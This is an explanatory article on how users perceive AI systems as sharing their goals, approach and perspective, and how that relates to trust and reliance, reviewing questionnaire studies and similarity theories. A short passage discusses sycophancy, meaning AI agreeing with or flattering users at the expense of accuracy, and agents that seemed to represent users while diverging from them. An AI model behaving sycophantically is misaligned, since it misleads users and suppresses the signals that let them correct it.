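# Perceived alignment between people and AI systems in goals, approaches and perspectives, and its effect on trust

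## What it means for an AI to seem to share your goals, approach and perspective

Perceived alignment is a user's impression that an AI system shares their goals, would approach a task as they would, or sees a situation the way they do. Researchers in human-computer interaction study it because people now take advice from AI systems on health, money and work, and this impression may affect whether they believe the advice and act on it. It is distinct from actual alignment, which is how well the system's behaviour serves the user's goals and values.

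Most of these systems are chatbots built on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in vast amounts of writing. Developers then train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, to make its replies helpful, balanced and polite.

### Goals, approach and perspective

In *On the Same Page* (2025), Liang and Banks distinguish three kinds of perceived alignment, based on what 162 ChatGPT users wrote about an exchange with the chatbot. Goal alignment means that the AI works toward the outcome the user wants. Approach alignment means that it uses the method the user would use, and perspective alignment means that it interprets the situation from the user's viewpoint. Together, the three form one of eight themes Liang and Banks found in perceived shared understanding, the wider impression that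 user and AI understand a situation in the same way.

Suppose a woman with a chronic illness has been off work for eight months and asks a chatbot to help her plan a return. She can manage six hours at a desk on some days and hardly one on others. She wants her old job back and wants to still have it in two years. She prefers to plan from her worst days and add hours only after a steady month. She sees the illness as a lasting part of her life that work has to fit around.

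The chatbot matches her goal if its plan protects her chances of keeping the job, but not if it steers her toward the quickest possible return to full-time hours or an easier job she never asked about. It matches her approach if its first questions are about the worst days, but not if it works backwards from the employer's full-time timetable, adding four hours every Monday. It matches her perspective if it treats a bad week as an ordinary part of the illness, but not if it congratulates her on being nearly back to normal.

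A chatbot can get her goal, approach or perspective wrong and still get the other two right. Its plan may aim at keeping her job and start from her worst days, but be worded as if she will recover. It may accept that the illness is permanent but conclude that she should resign. Or its plan may match her aim and her view of the illness but use Monday increments, which are not how she would approach it.

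Goals, approach and perspective are less separate than the example suggests. Someone who expects a full recovery will probably set a different target, so perspective affects goals. Goals also depend on values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes values (lasting priorities that guide a person across situations) from goals (concrete ends within one task) and preferences (rankings of the options at hand), and notes that a goal does not always reveal the values behind it. The woman's employer, for example, also wants her back, perhaps to avoid the cost of hiring someone else. A chatbot that planned her return for the employer's reasons would look perfectly aligned with her until keeping the job began to conflict with staying well.

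*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar scheme with three categories. Specification alignment, or agreement on what the AI should do, is close to goal alignment. Process alignment, or agreement on how the AI should do it, resembles approach alignment but is less demanding, because it concerns the user's ability to see and steer the method, which need not resemble the user's own. For example, an image generator starts from random noise, as no illustrator would, but a user with good controls can still direct it. Evaluation alignment concerns whether the user can check and understand the result. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that a model can give correct answers and still fail at this if it leaves users unable to verify them. The 2023 scheme has no category for perspective.

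### The impression and the fact

Hegemann and colleagues observe that users cannot inspect a system's internal objectives, so they judge alignment by the behaviour they see. Liang and Banks likewise state that perceived shared understanding is a person's interpretation, not an actual match between what the person knows and what the AI contains. Perceived and actual alignment can therefore vary separately, which gives four combinations.

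An AI system's alignment with a user can be both felt and real, or neither. Hegemann and colleagues showed people a chat in which a user asks an AI travel agent for a budget trip to London, and the agent plans one to London, England. In another version, where alignment is neither felt nor real, the agent picks London, Ontario, and ignores the budget. Viewers gave this version much lower ratings for delivering what the user wanted, and such failures are annoying but easy to catch.

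Alignment that a user feels but does not have is harder to catch. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build AI agents that would express each person's preferences about household energy. Participants corrected their agent's description of them, tested it and refined it, and 10 of the 12 then strongly agreed that it represented them well. But on a fresh set of scenarios, the agents' answers matched their owners' inconsistently. The agents never chose "neither", though the people sometimes did. In every outright disagreement about whether to slow electric car charging when renewable generation was low, the agent was in favour and its owner was against.

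Fell cautions that people's views on unfamiliar topics shift from week to week, so the later survey is not a fixed standard of truth. The firmer finding is that the agents leaned in common directions, which no participant could have noticed because each saw only one agent. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, could widen the gap further. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that sycophancy may suppress the signal that would otherwise prompt a user to correct the system.

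An AI can also be aligned with a person without seeming so to them. The chatbot might propose two half-days a week when the woman had hoped for four. She takes this as a lack of faith in her, although it is the pace that would keep her in the job. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to trust automatic systems, describes a similar, older case in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. One operator in the same fieldwork described the discomfort of working away from the sound of the boiler and the colour of the fire. The comparison is loose, since nobody seems to have asked the operators whether the controllers shared their aims, but the controllers could have helped them and still felt wrong to some of them.

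An AI can actually be aligned with a person without resembling them. A chatbot that plans in a way its user never would may serve that user better than one that copies their approach, so a mismatch in approach does not by itself mean that something is wrong.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the AI being wrong or working against them. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the AI's output. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction.

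Researchers often use the word "trust" loosely. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues, 2022) examined 23 publications and found that only seven defined it. Lee and See had earlier tried to clarify the term by describing a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is the attitude and reliance is the action. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

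The woman could likewise rate the chatbot's trustworthiness six out of seven and never show the plan to her manager, or rate it two and use the plan anyway because the meeting is tomorrow and she has no other plan.

Studies that measure both trust and dependence find that the two are only loosely related, though estimates of the correlation differ. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed such studies and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. A more recent experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found a moderate correlation (r = 0.425), so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the differences in how readily people followed the AI's recommendation.

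Sometimes people's behaviour towards AI contradicts their attitude to it. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted the competence of AI, citing made-up facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. The study attributes this to the social advantages of asking a machine instead of a human expert. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then reconsider after either a conversation with an AI or a one-line hint attributed to it. Participants judged the conversational adviser more likely to be mistaken than the hint, but deferred to it far more often. When the adviser had a good record and people learned the right answer after each question, they deferred to the conversational adviser 67% of the time and to the hint 25% of the time.

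None of this says whether relying was wise. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure it and found two main ways of counting. The traditional count looks only at the advice and the final decision. A newer one, which they call the appropriateness view, also records what the person thought beforehand. Suppose the woman wants to know whether working part-time at first will reduce her sick pay, a question with a correct yes-or-no answer:

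| Her first answer | Chatbot's answer | Her final answer | Traditional count | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect reliance on herself |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct reliance on herself |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect reliance on the AI |
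| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

In the last four rows, the chatbot agrees with her from the start. The newer method leaves these rows out because there is no way to tell from agreement whether she used the advice or merely shared its conclusion. This matters for perceived alignment because an AI that seems to think as its user does will often agree with the user, and reliance is hardest to observe when they agree. People may also check the AI least in those exchanges. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which agreement with an AI's conclusion reduced scrutiny of its reasoning. Raees and Papangelis warn that people can express high trust in a system that aligns with them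 without any objective sign that they rely on it appropriately.

The table works for sick pay but not for whether she should go back at all. That question may have no single correct answer, so "appropriate" there has to mean something closer to serving her own considered values.

### What trust in a machine rests on

Lee and See also sorted the grounds for trust named in fourteen earlier works, most of them about trust between people, into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable, predictable and capable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its procedures suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. Among people, the equivalent of purpose is benevolence, the belief that the other party's motives match one's own.

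Perceived alignment in goals, approach or perspective is distinct from performance, which is a matter of competence. A chatbot may seem to share all three with its user and still get the sick-pay rules wrong.

Approach alignment belongs with process because both concern method, but it also requires that the method be the user's own. An operator can trust a procedure that is intelligible and suited to the job without ever having thought of using it. The woman could likewise find the Monday timetable intelligible and suitable, yet still alien to her.

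Goal alignment belongs with purpose, but Lee and See recognized that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers. If the woman feels that the chatbot is on her side, she must therefore be either guessing about the company behind it, which raises the separate matter of trust in developers, or reading a motive into the machine. Lee and See expected people to read motives into machines more as machines took on human features such as speech. Because machines lack intentions, some philosophers regard all trust in them as a mistake. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, reply that people experience the relationship as one of trust even when they know that the assistant is not a moral agent, and that this leaves them exposed to harm.

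People also infer one ground for trust from another. In Lee and See's account, they take good performance as a sign of a sound process, and a process that makes sense as a sign of a purpose. So when the chatbot opens by asking the woman about her worst days, she may conclude that it is meant to serve her interests, although the question is evidence only of its method.

Perspective does not fit well anywhere in this scheme. The research behind it dealt with autopilots, navigation systems and process plants, which don't express a view of the operator's life that the operator could share or reject, whereas a chatbot does so in almost every reply. Value congruence, which falls under purpose, comes close, but the chatbot could rank health above work just as the woman does and still write as if she will recover from her illness. Openness, the willingness to give and receive ideas, falls under process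 and also comes close, but a chatbot could invite her corrections in every reply while making the same assumption. A questionnaire covering only performance, process and purpose might record her as satisfied and miss her one complaint.

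## What users report, and how perceived alignment is measured

Liang and Banks started by asking ChatGPT users to describe in their own words how they and the chatbot had understood a situation similarly or differently, because a questionnaire can capture only the complaints its designers thought of. Other researchers have written questionnaires that turn such impressions into scores. Some items are worded so much like questions about trust that they are bound to produce a link between perceived alignment and trust.

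### What ChatGPT users described

Liang and Banks recruited 59 people through their own networks and online forums, and 103 students who took part for course credit. They randomly assigned each person to choose either a successful or an unsuccessful exchange with ChatGPT, which gave them 74 successes and 88 failures. Participants pasted up to three turns of the exchange into the survey, then explained how they and the AI seemed to understand the situation similarly and how they seemed to understand it differently. Everyone answered both questions, so even participants who chose a successful exchange had to name a difference.

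Liang coded the answers and grouped the codes into themes, and Banks then challenged the groupings. They settled on eight themes. Five appeared in answers to both questions, while the last three in the table appeared only when people described differences.

| Theme | What it covers | What one user reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Whether the AI grasps the user's words and intentions | It understood "industry speak" |
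| Aligned operation | Whether the AI shares the user's perspective, approach and goals | "We were heading in the same direction" |
| Fluidity | Whether the conversation holds together from turn to turn | Partway through a fantasy story, it seemed to forget that the story was fantasy |
| Satisfaction with outcomes | Whether the answer is accurate and meets expectations | It kept repeating wrong answers |
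| Contextual awareness | Whether the answer fits the situation and the real world | It understood the situation but not the current tax law |
| Lacking human-like abilities | Whether the AI takes the initiative and offers personal insight | It never asked whether it had answered the question fully |
| Computational limitations | Technical limits on what the AI can do | It could not find an article from its full title |
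| Suspicion | Whether the user doubts the answer | Its logic "seems confused" |

Liang and Banks sort these themes into three groups. Fluency, fluidity and aligned operation describe the interaction itself. Satisfaction and suspicion are judgements of its outcome. Contextual awareness and the two themes about the AI's shortcomings depend on what the user thinks an AI is. Some of the complaints are out of date. For example, one participant objected that ChatGPT had no access to current events, a limit that web search has since largely removed.

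Participants described perceived alignment, which falls under the theme of aligned operation, in short, everyday remarks. On goals, one participant reported that their understanding was similar to ChatGPT's "in terms of task goal". On approach, another wrote that it tackled the problem "in the same way that I would've approached it". On perspective, a participant wrote, "My unique perspective, emotional understanding, and personal context differ from those of the AI."

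Goals and approach are hard to tell apart even in these few remarks. The participant who mentioned the task goal also wrote that they and ChatGPT "both tried to find the optimal price" for maximum profit. Liang and Banks count this as a shared approach, but it reads at least as naturally as a shared goal, since two people can both want the most profitable price and disagree about how to find it.

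Every remark that Liang and Banks quote about perspective describes a difference, while every remark they quote about goals or approach describes agreement. They don't report how many participants made each kind of remark, so this may reflect their choice of examples. But under another theme, lacking human-like abilities, a participant made a similar complaint, contrasting an understanding that came from "personal life experiences" with one that came from online research. For users like these, better wording might not make a chatbot seem to share their perspective. If the woman planning her return to work believes that only someone who has been ill can see her illness as she does, a chatbot could describe it exactly as she would and still seem to have a different perspective.

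One remark, which Liang and Banks categorize as suspicion, links these impressions to behavior. ChatGPT had given a participant a list of books of account, the ledgers in which a business records its transactions. Many were new to the participant, who became suspicious and "only took those that are familiar to me". This selective reliance would exclude invented items, but also any correct ones the participant did not already know, and finding those was presumably much of the reason for asking.

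These findings come from a convenience sample with an average age of 26, who recalled exchanges they had chosen themselves with a single chatbot. One person did most of the coding, and someone else might have divided the answers differently, as the remark about prices suggests. Asking for successful and unsuccessful exchanges probably led people to write about results, which may be one reason satisfaction became a theme. The study helps explain what people mean when they say that an AI sees things as they do, but because Liang and Banks did not measure trust, it cannot show whether people trust the AI more as a result.

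### Questionnaires and what they capture

Researchers use many different questionnaires to measure how people perceive AI systems, and their studies have few in common. *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) reports that 81 studies from a conference series on virtual agents used 89 questionnaires between 2013 and 2018, and that 76% of these appeared in only one paper. Two studies that both report on "alignment" or "similarity" may therefore have asked people quite different questions.

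Several instruments measure something close to perceived alignment. Liang and Banks (2025) turned their earlier work into a self-report scale in *Perceived Shared Understanding Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*. Liang, Crowston and You, in *The Task Matters*, adapted seven items on similarity from research on managers and their subordinates. Hegemann and colleagues built the 13-item Perceived Value Alignment Scale. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, introduced two scales, one for how cooperative an AI partner seems and one for the sense of being a team.

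Two older questionnaires come from outside AI research. Michael Siegrist and colleagues devised a questionnaire on value similarity to study public trust in institutions that manage risks. The attitude homophily scale comes from research on communication between people ("homophily" is the tendency of similar people to associate).

| Questionnaire | What respondents judge | Kind of alignment |
|---|---|---|
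| Seven similarity items | "ChatGPT and I handle this task in a similar way"; "ChatGPT and I see things in much the same way" | Approach and perspective |
| Value similarity questionnaire | Whether the other party shares their values and goals, thinks as they do and acts as they would | All three, in one score |
| Attitude homophily scale | Whether the other party thinks and behaves like them | Perspective and approach, loosely |
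| Perceived Value Alignment Scale | Whether the system "prefers a different outcome than I do"; whether it "can put itself in my shoes" | Mainly goal and perspective |
| Perceived shared understanding scale | Whether the AI understands things as a human would | Perspective, indirectly |
| Perceived Cooperativity Scale | Whether "the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve" | None directly |
| Teaming Perception Scale | Among other things, whether each partner put the shared goal first | Goal, in part |

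None of these instruments gives separate scores for goal, approach and perspective. Suppose the woman's chatbot writes about her illness just as she would but plans her return in Monday increments. On the seven similarity items of Liang and colleagues, she would agree that she and the chatbot see things in much the same way and disagree that they handle the task in a similar way. Her average score would look like that of someone who felt lukewarm about everything. People in the experiment for which the researchers adapted these items tended to answer all seven alike (internal consistency was 0.93, where 1 is the maximum). That justifies averaging the items, but the average cannot show whether approach or perspective matters more. None of the items concerns goals.

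The Perceived Value Alignment Scale makes a different distinction, between value understanding (whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user) and value manifestation (whether its actions and results reflect what matters). To build the scale, Hegemann and colleagues gathered 1,429 items from existing questionnaires, removed duplicates and irrelevant ones, and asked seven experts to rate the remaining 274. They then gave the 106 most relevant items to people who had just watched or read one of six scenarios, including a household robot, a self-driving car and a chat with a travel agent. Factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people answer in similar ways, produced two groups. In the final scale, eight items measure value understanding and five measure value manifestation. The answers did not divide into values, goals and preferences, the three levels in the researchers'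 initial definition.

The distinction is useful because a chatbot could write sensitively about the woman's bad weeks and still give her the Monday timetable. She might then rate it high on understanding and low on manifestation. But the two groups may partly reflect how the items are worded. All five manifestation items are negative, such as "led me away from what I wanted", and all eight understanding items are positive. Survey respondents often answer negative items alike because they are negative. The manifestation group originally included one positive item, about being able to influence the system's decisions, but Hegemann and colleagues removed it because it fitted so badly in a second sample.

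Their comparison of scenarios suggests that grammar is not the whole explanation. Each person saw only one system: a careful self-driving car, a risky one, the travel agent that chose the right London, or the one that chose London, Ontario. Manifestation scores differed by about 0.8 standard deviations between the two cars and nearly 1.0 between the two travel agents. Understanding scores differed much less, by about 0.2 and 0.5. Such unequal gaps would be surprising if the two sets of items differed only in wording.

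Another problem is that the misaligned systems in those scenarios also performed badly. A viewer might give the Ontario travel agent a low score for its obvious mistake without thinking that it had different priorities. To show that the scale measures alignment and not competence, researchers would need a system that competently pursues something the user does not want, such as a travel agent that finds the right London but fills the trip with expensive hotels.

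Attig and colleagues used something closer to this when they had 182 people correct factual errors in encyclopedia articles with the help of four versions of a chatbot. One version helped with the corrections but also simplified the text, against the user's aim. Another did not help with the facts, though it seemed able to correct spelling. Comparing ratings of these two versions would help distinguish a capable assistant with a partly different aim from a useless one.

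### Questions that people find hard to answer

Attig and colleagues also found that users struggle to answer some questions about alignment. They had 94 students play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on limited hints. Each student played with another person, with an AI that followed rules drawn from human play, and with an AI that had learned by playing with the rule-following one. After rating each partner, the students said how confident they were in their answers.

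On the cooperativity scale, participants felt least sure about the item closest to approach alignment, which asked whether the partner was "able to realize that we had different approaches to achieving the goal". Answers to it were also only weakly related to answers on the rest of the scale when the partner was a person or the rule-following AI, and Attig and colleagues dropped it. Hegemann and colleagues kept the item in their own 13-item scale, but it has the lowest loading, a measure of how closely an item follows the group of items it belongs to. Its loading is 0.47, while every other item's is at least 0.67.

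The item's wording may be the cause. It assumes a difference in approach, so a person whose partner worked exactly as they did could not answer it sensibly. It is also about whether the partner noticed the difference, and an AI might notice that its user works differently without changing how it works itself. Liang and colleagues' similarity items address approach more directly.

The students had similar difficulty judging goals. On the teaming scale, they were least confident about whether their partner had put the shared goal ahead of its own. Attig and colleagues point out that the rules of Hanabi give all players the same goal, which leaves a partner little of its own to put aside. The question would make more sense for a chatbot, but it might be no easier to answer, since users have to guess the system's aims from its replies.

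The cooperativity scale avoids that guess by having users rate whether the agent's aim was clear. Users can find an aim clear without sharing it. The woman could agree strongly that the chatbot "made clear what it wanted to achieve" if it announced that it would have her back to full-time hours by spring.

Users' ratings of their own contribution to the partnership are a poor guide to the AI. The Hanabi players rated their own contribution at 4.5 out of 6 with a human partner, 4.7 with the rule-following AI and 4.6 with the self-taught one. They rated their partner's contribution at 4.4 for the human, 3.9 for the rule-following AI and 2.4 for the self-taught one. Attig and colleagues suspect that people tend to see themselves as cooperative whoever their partner is, though the game also gave them little chance to be uncooperative.

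### When the link with trust is built in

If a researcher measured shared understanding by averaging answers to items on all eight of Liang and Banks's themes, a finding that people with higher scores trusted the AI more would be partly circular. The average would include satisfaction with the outcome and suspicion of the answer, and Liang and Banks describe suspicion as a sign of compromised trust. A user's doubt about an answer would therefore lower both their score for shared understanding and their score for trust.

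A score for shared understanding that combines perceived alignment with satisfaction can correlate strongly with trust even if perceived alignment is unrelated to trust. Suppose the score is the average of the two, they have equal variance, and perceived alignment is unrelated to both satisfaction and trust. If satisfaction correlates with trust at 0.7, the score will correlate with trust at 0.7 divided by the square root of 2, or about 0.5. Researchers would normally consider that a strong result, but it would be due entirely to satisfaction.

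Ratings can also correlate because one impression influences another. If the woman notices that the chatbot starts from her worst days, as she would, and concludes that it is good at planning, her sense of alignment will increase her trust, and both ratings will rise. Fitrianie and colleagues make the general point that grouping items by their correlations cannot show whether the items reflect a single impression or two separate impressions, one of which causes the other. Researchers have to settle that by examining the items' wording or running experiments.

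The Perceived Value Alignment Scale is partly circular by that test. Its manifestation items include "I was disappointed by how [this system/agent] interpreted my input" and a statement that the outcome did not match what the respondent had aimed for. A person could agree with either because the system was incompetent. Hegemann and colleagues predicted that, of the trust measures, manifestation would correlate most strongly with ratings of reliability and competence, because both concern whether the system produces the desired outcome. The results confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.64 for the trust questionnaire as a whole.

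None of the value understanding items expresses disappointment or judges a result, yet value understanding still correlated with overall trust at 0.60, so satisfaction with outcomes cannot explain all of the correlation. But some of the items praise the system's abilities. For example, a person could agree that a system "understands the world around us" while disliking its priorities.

The scale's six-item short form omits the items on disappointment and mismatched outcomes, and its correlation with overall trust is 0.73. It keeps the item "I reject [this system/agent]'s preferred action", which is a problem for studies of reliance because people who reject what an AI proposes are, almost by definition, not relying on it. If a study used the short form to predict whether people follow an AI's advice, the predictor would partly measure the outcome.

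The Perceived Cooperativity Scale similarly overlaps with measures of trustworthiness. Attig and colleagues based its items on eight qualities of a good partner in joint work. One of these, reliability, is also a standard component of trustworthiness. The scale's correlation with the system's perceived trustworthiness averaged 0.66 across five sets of ratings. Attig and colleagues warn that people completed all the questionnaires in one sitting, which tends to raise correlations regardless of the items' content.

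The seven similarity items are less circular, since none mentions satisfaction, doubt or reliability. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, they correlated with trust at only 0.33 across all tasks, so similarity accounted for about 11% of the differences in trust. Value manifestation accounted for about 41% in the study by Hegemann and colleagues. Circular items would produce a gap in this direction, but so could other differences between the studies. Hegemann and colleagues' participants watched or read about a system, whereas Liang and colleagues' participants did a task themselves before seeing ChatGPT's answer. Liang and colleagues' experiment also pooled four kinds of task, and similarity may not matter equally in all of them.

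Even these items have some of the same problem. One concerns "coming up with a similar solution", and one of the tasks was a number puzzle with a single correct answer. Anyone who solved it and then saw ChatGPT solve it too had reason to call ChatGPT both similar and competent. The trust items in this experiment were also about competence and reliability, with statements such as "I am confident that ChatGPT can work well on this task". They do not cover whether the user would accept being vulnerable to ChatGPT's mistakes. The trust items in Fitrianie and colleagues' questionnaire include "I can rely on" the agent, which is closer to an intention to act.

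The evidence on Liang and Banks's own scale is encouraging but incomplete. Hegemann and colleagues borrowed three of its items for their value understanding group and reworded them to apply to any system. The items cover whether the AI is aware of the meaning in the interaction, understands things as a human would and understands the world. None is about satisfaction with the outcome or suspicion of the answer, so they don't have the fault in its obvious form. They are weak evidence about the rest of the scale, because Hegemann and colleagues chose them for how well they measured understanding, and items on satisfaction or suspicion were unlikely to be chosen on that basis. Anyone using the full scale to predict trust would need to check its other items for both.

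The three borrowed items also leave out the user's own view. An AI that "understands things as a human would" might understand them as the woman's manager does rather than as she does. Liang and Banks similarly could not always tell from their survey answers whether people were comparing the AI with themselves or with their idea of how humans in general think.

Researchers can remove much of the circularity by leaving out items on satisfaction, doubt and reliability before they compare a score with trust. Attig and colleagues also recommend having people complete the questionnaires at different times and checking the scores against behaviour, such as how often people follow or override the AI's suggestions. Timing also matters because someone who rates an AI's approach after reading its answer already knows whether they like the answer. The woman could instead rate the chatbot's opening questions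 before it shows her a plan, when she has seen something of how it works but has no result to like or dislike.

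## The view that similarity builds trust

Many researchers expect people to trust an AI system more when it seems to share their values, outlook or way of working, because people tend to trust one another on those grounds. The strongest form of this view is that such trust is reasonable as well as common.

### The argument from shared values

Suppose the woman planning her return to work asks the chatbot to write to her manager. It has to settle whether to mention her bad weeks, how firmly to ask for six-hour days, and what to leave out. She can read the letter, but she can't see what the chatbot might have written instead, and if she could judge every such choice herself she would hardly need the help. The argument for relying on shared values is as follows:

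1. The user cannot check everything the AI does, so using it leaves her vulnerable.
2. Someone who shares her values will choose as she would where she cannot look.
3. Signs that the AI shares her values are therefore a reason to accept the vulnerability.

A good track record would also be a reason for trust, but *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019), which concerns how one software agent should choose another to do a job for it, points out that past behaviour is little help in unfamiliar situations. In one of its examples, a client who values beauty can trust an architect who also values it to produce a beautiful design. That would apply even to a kind of building the architect had never attempted.

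The model divides trust into a part based on reliability and a part based on knowledge of the other agent, including its values. It scores the values by counting those the two agents share and subtracting the number of the first agent's values that conflict with the second's. Suppose the woman cares about health, honesty, independence and a steady pace, and the chatbot seems to care about health, honesty and speed. They share two values, and her steady pace conflicts with its speed, so the chatbot scores 1. If she has never used it before, the model sets reliability at zero and her trust depends on the values alone.

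Counting shared values treats them all as equally important, though a single conflict, such as one over pace, might matter more to a user than everything she and the chatbot have in common. A bigger difficulty is that shared values only indicate what someone will aim for. To make the choices the user would want, the other party must also be competent and know the relevant facts. An architect, for example, can love beauty but have no talent for designing beautiful buildings. Supporters of the view can accept that competence and knowledge matter too, since they need only claim that shared values are one good reason for trust.

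### Three theories of why similarity matters

The oldest theory behind this view comes from research on liking. In a typical experiment on similarity-attraction, people read a stranger's answers to an attitude questionnaire and like the stranger more if the answers resemble their own. Donn Byrne explained this in 1971 as reinforcement, in which people find agreement pleasant and come to associate that feeling with whoever agrees with them. On a rival account, people treat a stranger's attitudes as information. They think well of their own attitudes, so they infer that someone who shares them has other good qualities.

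Montoya and Horton (2013), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*, compared the two explanations across 240 laboratory studies. The effect of similarity on attraction varied with the proportion of attitudes that matched, how central those attitudes were and how salient the information was. This pattern largely fits the information account. If people trust an AI because they infer good qualities from its agreement, better information about its qualities could correct that inference, but it might do little to change a pleasant feeling produced by agreement.

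Salient value similarity, by contrast, is a theory about institutions, which people may trust without liking. In *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) proposed that people trust those who seem to share their salient values, meaning the values that matter to the issue. The glossary of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes their definition of social trust as willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, medicine and other matters of public safety. The public can rarely check such decisions, just as the woman cannot check all of the chatbot's.

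Siegrist and colleagues surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The answers fitted their model, in which shared values lead to trust, and trust leads people to see a technology as more beneficial and less risky. But a survey cannot establish that order, because someone who already likes nuclear power might trust the people who run it and assume that they have good values. In a later review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) acknowledges that most studies in the field are surveys that reveal little about causes. Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) and Eder and colleagues (2026) address the causal question for AI.

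Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) had already tested the theory by experiment in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*. They used a later version of it, in which people take advice for two separate reasons: trust in the adviser's motives, which depends on shared values, and trust in the adviser's competence, which depends on past accuracy. They asked 152 students in London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining and taking ecstasy. For each activity, students saw one figure from a government agency and another from a consumer organization. One adviser's figures typically differed from the true value by about 5%, and the other's by about 20%.

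The students saw a photograph of each adviser and a short text about the adviser's values. One adviser had given the same responses as the student to five statements, such as "money matters more than most things", and the other had given the opposite response to all five. The students made 16 estimates, seeing the true figure after each, then 16 more without feedback. Twyman and colleagues measured trust by ratings and by how close each student's estimates came to each adviser's figures.

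Students put more trust in an adviser who was more accurate, and in one who shared their values. These effects were independent, so there was no sign that students overlooked poor accuracy in an adviser who shared their values. Converting the published test statistic suggests that shared values accounted for about 6% of the variation in trust that the other factors left unexplained. Students also put somewhat more trust in an adviser of their own sex and age group, an effect of about 4% on the same measure.

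The experiment is good evidence that similarity affects how people use advice as well as what they say about it. It is weaker evidence that salient values cause this effect, because a person's views on money or sociability have little to do with how many scuba divers die. Students also had less reason to suspect an adviser with opposite values of slanting the figures, since they had just seen 16 true answers that would have shown how accurate each adviser was. Similarity-attraction would explain the result about as well.

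The link between value similarity and trust was also weaker than in earlier surveys. Students' scores on the value similarity questionnaire about their advisers correlated with their trust ratings at 0.25 in one half of the sample and 0.30 in the other, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 in two surveys about a nuclear waste agency. Twyman and colleagues suggest that the wider range of hazards in their experiment may explain the gap. Another possible reason is that people's existing opinions about nuclear waste influenced their answers about both the agency's values and its trustworthiness.

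People do not always want an institution to match them exactly. Palomo Vélez, Perlaviciute and colleagues (2024), in *Are we on the same page?*, studied trust in three institutions in the Dutch energy sector. People trusted an institution more when they cared strongly about the environment and it seemed to as well. But they also trusted it more when it seemed to care about the environment more than they did, or to be less selfish. Oddly, they rated its values as more similar to theirs in those cases too. Some of what people report as similarity may therefore be approval. A user who says that an AI shares her values may partly mean that she thinks its values are good.

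Shared reality theory holds that agreement builds trust by making people more confident in their own beliefs. A shared reality is the sense of having the same feelings, beliefs or concerns as someone else about something. According to *Merged Minds* (Rossignac-Milon, Bolger and colleagues, 2021), people seek it partly to feel connected and partly to establish what is true. If two people interpret an event in the same way, talking about it makes each surer of what happened, and each may come to trust the other as a source of truth. People are especially likely to seek such agreement about things they are unsure of, and the woman's illness, with its unpredictable weeks, is probably one of those things.

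In *The role of target-specific shared reality in interpersonal interactions* (Rossignac-Milon, Schmalbach and colleagues, 2024), 430 people in two studies chose between pairs of equally qualified job candidates. They then learned that another participant, Michael, had agreed with them every time, half the time or never. When he always agreed, their sense of shared reality with him averaged 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale in the two studies, compared with 2.5 and 2.1 when he never did. People with a stronger sense of shared reality also tended to trust his judgement more, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.75. Because the candidates were equally qualified, his agreement was no evidence that he was a good judge.

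Part of that correlation probably comes from how trust was measured. One trust item reads "one can rely on Michael's impression of the candidates", and it would be odd for someone who had formed the same impression to disagree. In the first of the two studies, all three items in the final trust scale were related to the agreement items at least as closely as to any other group of items.

Another study in the same paper helps separate agreement from general resemblance. In it, 232 people chatted by text in pairs to work out what was happening in two ambiguous pictures. Afterwards, they rated how similarly they and their partner saw the pictures, and how alike they were in personality and in general. The table shows how strongly each rating predicted two other impressions when the researchers considered both ratings together. The figures are standardized, so they can be compared.

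| What the participant felt about the partner | Seeing the pictures the same way | Being similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the partner's judgement | 0.59 | 0.24 |
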